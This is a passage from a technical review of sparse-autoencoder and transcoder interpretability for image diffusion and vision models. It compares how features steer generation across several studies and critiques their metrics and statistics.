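| down.2.1 | Composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects |
| mid.0 | Subtle things that are hard to describe |
| up.0.0 | Local details, such as the buttons on a suit |
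| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style |

Features of up.0.1 act locally. When the researchers strongly reduced a feature, pixels where it was active changed colour by an average of 125.0 out of a possible 765, and pixels elsewhere changed by 26.8. For down.2.1, the averages were 148.2 and 116.0, so changing one of its features affects almost the whole picture. (These figures follow the paper's text; its caption lists the two regions in the opposite order.) Features of up.0.0 often need suitable activity in other blocks to have an effect, much as door units produce a door only on a wall.

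For down.2.1, the researchers also tested whether turning on a feature produces the content that normally activates it. A language model wrote a caption for each feature based on the pictures in which it was most active. The researchers then gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt and turned on each feature with all the block's other features switched off. The resulting pictures had an average similarity of 0.19 to the captions, compared with 0.21 for pictures in which the feature was naturally most active and 0.12 for random pictures. Most of the similarity above the random level therefore remained when a feature was the only one active in its block.

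### Features against neurons

Surkov and colleagues built an editing benchmark called RIEBench to compare features with neurons. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig" in place of "bunny". The model draws both pictures from the same random noise, and a segmentation program marks the bunny and the pig. The test is to make the bunny more like the pig by transferring features from one picture to the other.

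The program selects features by their share of the total activation inside the marked regions:

$$\gamma_k = \frac{s_k^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_k^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}.$$

Here $s_k$ is feature $k$'s average activation in the region. If all activations add up to 300 in each region, a snout feature that averages 6 for the pig and 0 for the bunny scores 0.02. A big-eyes feature that averages 9 in both regions scores 0. The program adds the features with the highest scores and subtracts those with the lowest.

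CLIP similarity measures how well the new picture fits the second prompt. LPIPS measures how different the new picture looks from the original, by comparing the activations that the two pictures produce in an image classifier. A good edit raises CLIP similarity a lot and LPIPS only a little. The researchers drew a curve for each method by varying the number and strength of the transferred features.

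For the same visual change, features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did in every category except deleting an object. A common failure in that category was that the object moved to another part of the picture. The benchmark had 296 examples after manual checks, with 20 to 47 per category, so the results for some categories are based on few examples.

Part of the features' advantage may come from their location in the network. The neurons belong to the fully connected layers inside each block, but the SAE takes the block's whole update as input, including the contribution of its attention layers, so a feature can carry information that no neuron in the comparison has. Comparing the features with the 1,280 channels of the same update, which are units in the sense used for GANs, could isolate the benefit of sparse features. Surkov and colleagues' benchmark does not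 include those channels.

The experiment also includes a dense direction, which adds the pig region's entire update and subtracts the bunny region's, without an SAE. Sparse features did better in the same eight categories, but Surkov and colleagues call the dense method "highly effective". As they transferred more features, the result approached that of the dense method, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. This is expected, because the sum of all features is the reconstructed update. The advantage of sparse features is that a researcher can leave out most of the difference between the pictures.

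The benchmark results also support the idea that different blocks control different aspects of the image. Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, despite its strong effect on composition, probably because both pictures start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt and so already share a composition.

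### Layout early, style later

Studying how a feature's effect depends on timing requires an image generated over more than one step. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, 2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end. They labelled a feature with an object if the feature's active area overlapped the object in the finished image with an IoU above 0.5.

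Activations from the first step already predicted where objects would appear, with a mean IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. The predictions had almost stopped improving by the middle of the process.

To find out whether the layout could still be changed, the researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They strengthened its features there and suppressed them elsewhere. A segmentation model then located the object, for ten kinds of object and all four quarters. In a second test, they added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach scene or paintings at every position. They counted this as a success if the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels rose. Both tests used the block at the centre of the network:

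| Time of intervention | Object in the chosen quarter | Similarity to the style rose | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% for the first test. For the second, a change unrelated to the style would presumably raise the similarity in about half of the pictures. Adding a style feature early on rearranged the scene without giving it the style, while adding one in the middle changed the style and left objects where they were. Attempts to move an object at that middle stage mostly failed, although one turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book.

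Late interventions changed only fine texture. The 78% in the table overstates their effect, because the average gain in similarity was 0.006, compared with 0.021 in the middle. (The paper's text swaps the early and late success rates, but its results table gives them as above.)

The interventions also varied in strength, which complicates the comparison between stages. To move objects, Tinaz and colleagues set the strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the late stage. A higher setting might have moved more objects in the middle stage, though 400 already distorted the pictures. The late stage was also half as long as each of the others.

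It is also unclear whether the researchers steered the same style concept each time. They chose the cartoon, beach and painting features from the middle SAE and looked for counterparts in the other two by comparing labels. Because the labels name objects, a counterpart could be active on similar objects without representing the same style.

Tinaz and colleagues compared their results only with chance and the unedited pictures, so their study does not show whether raw units would do better or worse. Their SAEs for this block explained only 50% to 63% of the variation in its activations. The interventions left the unexplained part unchanged, and it may contain some of the information about an object's location.

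### One feature for the whole process

Using a separate SAE for each timestep makes it hard to follow a concept through the denoising process. Yeung and colleagues trained a single SAE on sequences of activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, taken at six points in the 50-step denoising process, so each feature has a direction for each of the six points.

The difficulty is that activations change slowly, so most of what a feature describes at one point merely carries over from the previous one. Yeung and colleagues therefore fit a linear prediction of each activation vector $a_i$ from the one before it, and train the SAE on the first vector and the remainders:

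$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Suppose an activation starts at 10 and shrinks by 10% between points, but something new adds 5 at the third point. The values are then 10, 9, 13.1 and about 11.8. Subtracting 90% of the previous value from each value after the first leaves about 0, 5 and 0, which shows that the new content arrived at the third point.

To steer with such a feature, the researchers turn its remainders $u_i$ back into directions for the original activations:

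$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i.$$

A change made at the third point therefore reaches the fourth in the form it would normally take there. This is closer to the model's ordinary behaviour than adding the same vector at every step.

The new SAE explained 31% of the variance of the remainders, compared with 18% for one trained on the raw sequences. It was worse at reconstructing the activations themselves (47% compared with 58%), but Yeung and colleagues report that this did not make steering worse. They also switched the prompt partway through generation and could tell from the features when the switch had happened. They compared different kinds of SAE with each other, so their results support choosing features that reveal timing but do not show whether features give better control than raw units.

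### D-Scope: from a phrase to a feature

Selecting features requires a second picture in RIEBench and labels in the method of Tinaz and colleagues. Xu and colleagues wanted to find a feature from a phrase such as "red dress". They worked with diffusion transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process one vector per patch. They trained 150 SAEs, covering two generators (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), five layers of each, three kinds of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Each SAE used 18,432 features to represent vectors of 1,152 numbers.

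Their program first builds an index. It generates 10,000 pictures and finds, for each feature, the 64 in which the feature is most active. It cuts out the patch around the strongest activation in each and passes the patches through SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, represents pictures and text as comparable vectors. The feature's entry $v_k$ is the average of the 64 vectors, weighted by activation. The program leaves out features active in fewer than 64 pictures.

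The simplest search turns the phrase into a vector $t$ and picks the feature whose entry is most similar. But "red dress" also describes a dress, so this may find a feature for dresses of any colour. The contrastive query removes the part of the phrase that is already true of the picture:

$$q = \frac{t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})}{\lVert t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\rVert}.$$

For example, let the first coordinate stand for "dress" and the second for "red". If "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" is (1, 0), a direct search gives the dress feature (1, 0) a score of 0.8 and the red feature (0, 1) a score of 0.6, so it picks dress instead of red. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), or about (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length 1, so the dress feature now scores −0.32 and the red feature 0.95. If the original prompt asks for a green dress, the program subtracts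 "green dress" instead.

A segmentation program marks the dress in the original picture. The generator then draws the picture again from the same noise and prompt, while the program adds the feature's direction inside the marked region at every step:

$$h' = h + M\,\rho\,R\,\hat u.$$

$M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, $\hat u$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $R$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and step. A strength $\rho$ of 0.3 therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation, so strengths are comparable between features.

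### How close does one feature come to a dense direction?

The test set has 1,000 cases, with 100 changes tested in ten contexts each. The changes concern colour, material, texture, local appearance and shape or state, such as opening a closed umbrella. The original prompt does not specify the property in half of the contexts and conflicts with the change in the other half.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues built a dense direction for every case. They generated a second picture from a prompt that described the desired change, and subtracted the average activation in the target region of the original from that of the new picture. They then added this direction in the same way as a feature. The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target region and the phrase, multiplied by 1,000. All results in this table are for SAEs from a middle layer:

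| Generator | Dense direction | Best SAE, contrastive query | Mean of 15 SAEs, contrastive | Mean of 15 SAEs, direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 (86%) | 30.6 (79%) | 21.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 (78%) | 19.9 (69%) | 17.9 |
| SANA, the slower model behind SANA-Sprint | 34.8 | 30.0 (86%) | 28.4 (82%) | 19.8 |

The contrastive query beat the direct one for all 15 SAEs in all three settings. A single feature, selected without a picture of the desired result, came impressively close to a direction calculated from such a picture. Colours and textures were easier to change than shapes or states.

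However, the dense direction often gave cleaner edits as well as stronger ones. Xu and colleagues measured the change outside the target region with LPIPS, also multiplied by 1,000. On SANA-Sprint, the change was 147.4 for the dense direction and 165.6 for the SAE with the largest gain. On the slower SANA model, the values were 219.2 and 242.0. Nitro was the only model where the best SAE features disturbed the surroundings slightly less than the dense direction did.

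These gains are also biased upward, because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths for each case and kept the one with the highest score. If a feature had no effect and its ten scores varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the best of them would still average about 7.7. They chose the strength for the dense direction in the same way, which reduces the bias in the percentages but does not remove it. For example, if the true gains were 20 for the feature and 30 for the dense direction, the feature would reach 67% of the dense result. If selection added 8 points to both, this would rise to 28/38, or 74%.

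The published comparison used SigLIP 2 to find the features, choose the strengths and score the results. Any quirk of the model that made a feature look right for "red dress" could therefore also have raised the edited picture's score. A second scoring model would reduce this problem. Choosing strengths for random features in the same way would show how much of the gain is due to chance, but the comparison included neither random features nor raw units.

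Even without these biases, the highest score would be a poor way to choose the steering strength. In Xu and colleagues' red dress example, raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

In a separate experiment with a better control, Xu and colleagues suppressed ten painting styles using SAeUron's rule, but with a single feature per style. The best SAE for SANA-Sprint suppressed the target style in 53.8% of pictures, and the best one for Nitro did so in 44.0%. When they used the feature for a different style, the rates fell to 3.5% and 1.2%. The effect therefore depends on choosing the right feature, not just on disturbing the layer. Still, about half of the pictures kept the target style, and the researchers had picked the best of 15 SAEs for each generator based on these same results.

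### Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee control

Researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of variation in the activations $x$ that its reconstruction $\hat x$ reproduces:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

One of Xu and colleagues' SAEs, from an early layer of Nitro, reached 0.9997 but used only 1.5% of its features (about 280 of 18,432) in the last stretch of training they checked. Of 184 features they sampled, only one was active in enough pictures for them to describe what it matched.

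The variance calculation pools the values of all units, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose unit A is always 99 or 101 and unit B is always −1 or 1. The variance of the pooled values is 2,501, and nearly all of it comes from the constant gap between the units. A reconstruction that always returns 100 for A and 0 for B contains no information about any particular picture, but it leaves a variance of only 1, so its EV is 0.9996. The difference between a red dress and a green one may account for only a small part of the total variance.

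A simple remedy is to set the SAE's constant offset to the average activation before training, so that the features do not have to represent it. This centring increased the share of features in use in every comparison. For two of the three kinds of SAE, it also improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. Four SAEs from the same middle layer of SANA-Sprint show how little explained variance says about control:

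| SAE | Explained variance | Features in the index | Gain with contrastive query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L1, centred | 0.946 | 15,754 | 33.4 |
| TopK, centred | 0.965 | 18,298 | 31.7 |
| JumpReLU, centred | 0.968 | 4,397 | 31.1 |
| JumpReLU, not centred | 0.967 | 2,255 | 25.6 |

To keep features sparse, L1 SAEs penalise the sum of their activations, TopK SAEs keep only the 64 largest, and JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero. The SAE with the worst reconstruction of the four gave the best control. Having more usable features helps up to a point, since the three weakest SAEs in every setting also had the fewest. Among the other 12, having more usable features went with better steering on the SANA models but worse steering on Nitro.

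*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found a similar mismatch in FLUX, a large diffusion transformer. According to Xu and colleagues, it compared several dictionary-learning methods, and high explained variance went together with many inactive features. It also steered FLUX with the features it found. Surkov and colleagues steered FLUX with features too, but they added a feature's direction to the output of every layer from the 18th onwards, although the SAE had learned it at the 18th. Their example pictures show that the direction is useful, but not how much control the feature has at the 18th layer alone.

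### Steering the text encoder

Some methods, including SAEdit (2025) and Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE, 2025), steer the text encoder and leave the image network unchanged. SNCE, described in the previous section, greatly reduced nudity by changing one or a few neurons. Those neurons are in the text encoder, so this result is not evidence that a single unit in the image network controls nudity.

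Changing a word's vector in the text encoder changes the keys and values that every cross-attention layer computes from it, at every denoising step. The image network then draws a red dress because its text conditioning has changed, just as it would if the prompt were edited. This can work even if no unit or sparse feature in the image network represents "red".

Xu and colleagues tried rewriting the prompt while keeping the random noise, which is an extreme version of changing the instructions. On SANA-Sprint, this raised the score by 37.9, about as much as the dense direction did. But the change outside the target region was 392.8, compared with 147.4 for the dense direction. On Nitro, it was 289.6 compared with 59.5. Steering a text feature is a milder change than rewriting the prompt and may disturb the picture less, but it can still affect every part that attends to the altered word.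 A direction added in the image network can be limited to the patches that show the dress, though later layers may still spread its effect.

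## How are features that respond to the same images told apart?

Two sparse features can be active in the same places in the same photographs and still represent different things. In an example from Gu and colleagues, one feature responds to whether a bird's feathers are striped, and another responds to how dense the stripes are. The images that activate them most strongly look much the same, because densely striped birds activate both.

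Some invented activations illustrate the problem:

| Feathers | Presence feature | Density feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| A few stripes | 5 | 1 |
| Many stripes | 5.2 | 6 |

Both features respond most strongly to an image of a densely striped bird. Their active regions cover the same feathers in that image, so IoU does little to tell them apart. The bird with a few stripes would distinguish them, but someone who looks only at the strongest images never sees it.

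### Turning one feature up and down

Gu and colleagues' method, RecSAEI, changes one feature and then draws a picture from the altered activations. They applied it to two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which represent a photograph as 256 patches with 1,024 numbers each. Their SAEs have 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active at a typical patch. The method has four steps:

1. A program runs the photograph through the network up to the second-to-last layer and records the feature's activation at every patch.
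2. It ranks the patches by activation and keeps the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the total, but never fewer than four patches.
3. At these patches, it multiplies the feature's activation by a factor $\gamma$ and adds only the resulting difference, $(\gamma-1)\,z_k w_k$, to the original vector.
4. It passes all the patches through the last layer and then through a decoder, a separate network that turns patch vectors back into an image.

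Suppose a feature has activations of 10, 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 at six patches and is inactive elsewhere. The total is 24, so the program must select patches whose activations add up to at least 19.2. The three strongest patches add up to 20, but the program must select at least four, so it also includes the patch with an activation of 2. It leaves the two weakest patches unchanged, which limits changes in parts of the image that have little to do with the feature.

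Comparing the pictures at low and high $\gamma$ separates the two stripe features, because one changes whether stripes appear and the other changes how dense they are. The images that most strongly activated another feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the birds were also in flight or had prominent tails. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour rather than pose.

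### Which evidence helps most?

Gu and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to test whether such pictures help beyond a few chosen examples. The model received evidence about a feature, then two new photographs, and had to pick the one that activated the feature more strongly. The photographs in each pair were very similar overall, but the feature's activation in one was less than 15% of its activation in the other. For each network on four sets of photographs, the researchers tested 1,000 features with five pairs each. Two sets show birds (NABirds and CUB), one shows cars, and ImageNet shows many kinds of things.

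These are the percentages of correct answers for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A one-sentence description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| High-activation examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High examples and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High and low examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
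| High examples, low examples and interventions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Low-activation examples helped much more than interventions did. On NABirds, adding them to high-activation examples raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while adding interventions raised it by 1.9. Low examples are also easier to produce, because they require no decoder. They rule out properties that appear whether or not the feature is active, much as D-Scope's contrastive query removes "dress" from "red dress". But they can't distinguish every pair of features. In the invented example, the plain bird has an activation of 0 for both stripe features, so using it as a low example doesn't show whether a feature responds to the presence of stripes or to their density.

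Adding interventions to high and low examples raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of network and data set. With 5,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so a single gain of this size would be weak evidence. Seven or more gains out of eight would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the interventions probably help, but only a little.

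Two details of the comparison could have inflated the gain. The instructions Gu and colleagues print for the condition that adds interventions mention a heat map of the feature's activity, but those for the condition with only high and low examples do not. If the model had no heat map in the simpler condition, the map could account for some of the improvement. Also, no condition used interventions on the wrong feature, so the test does not show how much the extra pictures would help if they were unrelated to the feature being explained.

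For DINOv3 on ImageNet, adding interventions to high examples lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, a drop larger than any gain elsewhere. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the right photograph easier to pick. This explains why interventions might help little there, but not why they would lower accuracy. Of the four SAEs for DINOv3, the ImageNet one had the largest reconstruction error, so its features may be less clean and the pictures made from them more misleading.

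A written label also loses some of the information in the pictures. In a smaller test with 200 features, adding interventions to high and low examples raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when the model was given the pictures. When it was given only a sentence written from the same pictures, accuracy stayed at about 67%. The IoU for these sentences ranged from 0.232 to 0.248 and did not rise with better evidence, which is expected when the competing properties occupy the same pixels.

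### Does the feature or the decoder cause the change?

The decoder may add details, like the generators used to visualize a classifier's concepts. If birds with bright white tails usually have them fanned out, the decoder may fan out the tail even when the feature only makes it whiter. RecSAEI avoids a diffusion model's repeated denoising, which Gu and colleagues regard as a source of uncertainty, but this does not remove the problem.

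If white tails and fanned tails always occurred together, the prediction test could not show which one the feature responds to, because an explanation naming either would predict its activation equally well. Choosing pairs of very similar photographs reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the photographs in a pair may still differ in both properties.

Gu and colleagues checked whether the drawn picture contains the requested change by running it through the network again. A single patch feature moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. The other 35.6% includes cases where the feature did not move at all. The average rank correlation between the strength of the intervention and the feature's response was 0.71. The pictures therefore usually show something related to the feature, but a single picture is unreliable evidence of what the feature represents. The errors could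 come from the SAE, the decoder or both.

This check covers only the target feature, so it would not detect a fanned tail. Comparing the other features' activations and drawing the same change with a second decoder would help, as with pictures of a classifier's concepts.

### Features for the whole image

DINOv3 also computes one summary vector for the whole image, and features of this vector often describe broader concepts. The decoder cannot draw from it, so Gu and colleagues look for patch features that influence the summary feature and change those instead. A program calculates how quickly the summary feature's activation would rise if the vector at patch $p$ changed, written $g_p$. It then gives patch feature $k$ the score

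$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \bigl|\,z_{p,k}\,(g_p\cdot w_k)\,\bigr|.$$

A patch feature scores highly only if it is active in the image and its decoder direction affects the summary feature. Suppose feature A has an activation of 0 and an influence of 0.02 per unit, and feature B has an activation of 240 and an influence of 0.004 per unit. Multiplying the two gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.96, although A has more influence per unit. When the researchers ranked features by influence alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the relevant part of the image.

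The program combines the decoder directions of the highest-scoring features and adds the result to the patches. After the round trip, the summary feature had moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

For comparison, the researchers moved the patches directly along $g_p$, the fastest way to raise the summary feature's activation inside the network. At one strength, this raised the activation by 342.5. But when they drew the picture and ran it through the network again, the activation was 18.5 below its starting level, because the picture had collapsed. A combination of 256 patch features raised the activation by only 99.8 inside the network, but 33.9 of that remained after they drew the picture and ran it through again. A large change in a feature's activation inside the network may therefore not appear in the picture.

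### A feature can be active away from its cause

The place where a feature is active may not show what it responds to. Patches exchange information through attention, so a patch may carry information about something elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature that they call "Despair". In one picture it is most active on the floor in the background, but a heap of spilled pills activates it, and only when the picture also contains a frowning face.

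To find what caused a feature to activate, a program works backwards from the activation and calculates how much each patch of the original image contributed. Han and colleagues tested these contributions by starting with a blank image and inserting patches one by one. The feature's activation recovered faster when they inserted the patches with the largest contributions first than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active.

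This can separate features with the same top images. If a feature's top images show roaring animals, with the activity centred on the mouth, someone might label it "open mouth". Han and colleagues found that one such feature also depends on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" is a better label. They inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and judged that about 14% at layer 22 were active in a different part of the image from the part that caused the activity, but few were in the layers before the ninth. These judgements are subjective, but they suggest that the mismatch affects only a minority of features, mostly in late layers.

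RecSAEI would not reveal the pills either. It changes a feature at the patches where that feature is active, so for "Despair" it would redraw the floor. Han and colleagues study what activates the feature, while Gu and colleagues study what the feature changes.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure this difference with two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly captures patterns in the input, and an output feature if changing it affects the output in a way people can understand. They worked with two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, which outputs a probability for every possible next token.

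Both scores use a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that a feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly. A program obtains the list by applying the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to the feature's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the tokens $T$ that most strongly activate the feature which also appear in this list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

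If 16 of a feature's 20 most activating tokens are on its list, the score is 0.8.

For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the feature. They take the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

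$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

A token that rises to first place with a probability of 0.8, from a probability close to zero, gives a score of about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing a sentence after "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Most of the features Arad and colleagues sampled had a high value for at most one of the two scores. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical of the last third.

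Arad and colleagues recommend discarding features with low output scores before steering, and report that this makes SAE steering two to three times as effective on a public benchmark. Only part of that improvement comes from the filter. At one layer, the benchmark's creators reported a score of 0.191, while Arad and colleagues got 0.293 without any filter and 0.546 with the strictest one, so filtering less than doubled the score. At another layer, the three scores were 0.140, 0.387 and 0.470, and filtering added only about a fifth.

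It is also unclear how far the pattern applies to image models. A language model predicts the *next* token, so a feature that produces "hair" may well be active on the words before "hair". It then gets a low input score even if it responds to those words consistently. In an image generator, a feature that is active at a patch usually affects the picture at the same patch, so what activates it and what it produces may match more often.

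The closest test on image features comes from *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. It divides features by whether they score above average for interpretability and for steerability, and gives three such breakdowns of 65,536 features each:

| Breakdown | Only interpretable | Only steerable | Both | Both, if the scores were unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 19.9% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 17.0% |
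| Second | 23.4% | 23.8% | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| Third | 14.5% | 42.8% | 11.9% | 14.4% |

The last column multiplies the total share of interpretable features by the total share of steerable ones. The actual shares are close to this product, so knowing whether a feature is interpretable is little help in predicting whether it is steerable. This suggests that someone who picks an image feature by its top images has to test its effect separately. The ratings don't show that the two properties exclude each other, and they differ from Arad and colleagues' scores.

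### Tracing a reflection to an earlier layer

If two features in different layers respond to the same thing, one may be causing the other to activate. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, looked for such connections in FLUX.1 [schnell], a version of FLUX that makes an image in four steps. Instead of SAEs, they used transcoders, which predict a fully connected layer's output from its input using a sum of sparse features. With transcoders, they could calculate how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one.

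For a given prompt and denoising step, their program holds the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation at the values they have in that run. It also keeps the same set of features active. What remains of the computation is linear, so the value of a target feature, before its activation function, is a sum of contributions. An earlier feature $i$ contributes

$$A_i = z_i\,(g\cdot w_i),$$

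where $z_i$ is its activation, $w_i$ its decoder direction, and $g$ the rate at which the target rises as the earlier layer's output changes. A feature with an activation of 4 and an influence of 0.5 per unit contributes 2. One with an activation of 20 and an influence of 0.01 contributes only 0.2. The other terms in the sum come from the transcoders' errors, the model's inputs and a constant.

Mazur and colleagues found a feature in layer 12 that was active on reflections in water and mirrors but not on the objects reflected. On several prompts, the largest contribution to its activation by far came from a feature in layer 11 that was active in much the same places. Top images alone would not distinguish the two features. The researchers guessed that the layer 11 feature represents the reflection more narrowly and that the layer 12 feature also involves the reflection's surroundings.

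They tested this on 17 prompts with five images each, multiplying one feature's activation by −30 at every step. A person then compared each image with the original without knowing which feature had changed:

| Feature suppressed | Reflection removed or weakened | Surface still intact in those images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer 11 | 44 of 85 | 38 (86.4%) |
| Layer 12 | 48 of 85 | 18 (37.5%) |

The two features affected reflections about equally often, but suppressing the one in layer 12 usually deformed the water or mirror as well. Suppressing two other layer-11 features, whose contributions were about 1% of the main feature's, left all 85 images unchanged.

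This control shows that multiplying just any layer-11 feature by −30 does not remove reflections. But it is a lenient test, like a comparison with random units, because the two features may have been almost inactive. The labels also came from one annotator, and an AI model's labels matched them on only 63% of the images. The AI model labeled the reflection as gone or weakened in only 16 layer-11 images, but it still labeled the surface as intact more often for layer 11 than for layer 12.

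### A feature for dogs that holds back cats

Contributions can also be negative. In the part of FLUX that processes the prompt, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that was most active on the word "dog". Its top examples would suggest the label "dog", but it had many negative connections in the network that leads to a cat feature. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

Suppressing the model's dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Reversing the suspected suppressor alone never produced a cat. When the researchers did both, the dog became a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined intervention used weaker settings than the separate ones, so the comparison does not fully isolate the suppressor's effect. But it supports the idea that two features active on the same word can have different effects, one helping to produce the dog and the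 other suppressing a competing concept.

The researchers also compared attribution with simpler ways of selecting features. FLUX tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for a white one, so they suppressed a red feature together with three others. When the other three were those most often active alongside the red feature, 76.7% of images had the requested colour and 21.7% no longer showed a recognisable object. When the three were chosen by attribution, 82.1% had the requested colour and 13.8% no longer showed a recognisable object.

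The difference in colour is not statistically significant. The difference in destroyed objects was 2.5 points instead of 7.9 when an AI model labelled the same images. In this test, features that are merely active together with the target worked almost as well as features chosen for their contribution to it, though they may destroy more objects.

### Tying a feature to "smiling" by supervision

Some concepts involve several changes that nearly always happen together. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so a feature that is active on smiling faces might represent any of them. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses supervision to connect features with concepts, instead of inferring a feature's concept from the images that activate it most.

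They first train an SAE with 65,536 features on activations from the middle of a diffusion model that draws faces. For each concept, they then use 1,000 photographs to train a linear map from the feature activations $z$ to a change in the model's activations:

$$\Delta h = Wz + b.$$

The training rewards changes that, as measured by CLIP, move the picture from the original description towards the target one, such as a smiling face. It penalises differences between the edited picture and the original. The features with the largest weights in $W$ count as the concept's features. To test one, the researchers keep only its part of the map and multiply it by a chosen strength.

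They measure the result with the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), which divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes:

$$\mathrm{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}}+\epsilon}.$$

Classifiers score each attribute, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If an edit changes the score for smiling by 3 and those for four other attributes by 0.5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, the average side effect is 0.5 and the EPR is 6. The EPR would also be 6 if one of those four scores changed by 2 and the other three stayed the same, so the average can hide a serious side effect.

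For smiling, a single feature reached an EPR of 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five established editing methods. Passing the photographs through the model unedited gave 0.68. The lead was much smaller on the other four attributes, for example 1.06 against 1.04 for a big nose. Each result comes from 32 photographs and has a wide spread. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over photographs, the lead for smiling is about two standard errors, and the other four leads could easily be due to chance.

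EPR has weaknesses that Wu and colleagues' Attribute Dependency avoids. It does not adjust for classifiers whose scores cover different ranges or compare edits of the same strength. It also does not account for the direction of a change, so removing a smile counts as much as adding one. If the list of other attributes includes raised cheeks, EPR counts them as a side effect even though they are part of a smile.

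The experiment also gives only limited evidence that the selected feature represents smiling. To edit an image, He and colleagues add the corresponding column of $W$, which they trained specifically to produce a smile, rather than the feature's own decoder direction. The feature's activation only determines how strongly and where to add that column, so a feature that was active on every mouth might work just as well. In a separate test, the highest-ranked feature alone distinguished smiling from non-smiling faces with 67.1% accuracy, while the top 16 together reached 99.3%. Yet using more features to edit the picture lowered the EPR. Adding the feature's own decoder direction instead, or training the same map on a feature unrelated to smiling, would show how much of the smile comes from the feature and how much from the supervision.
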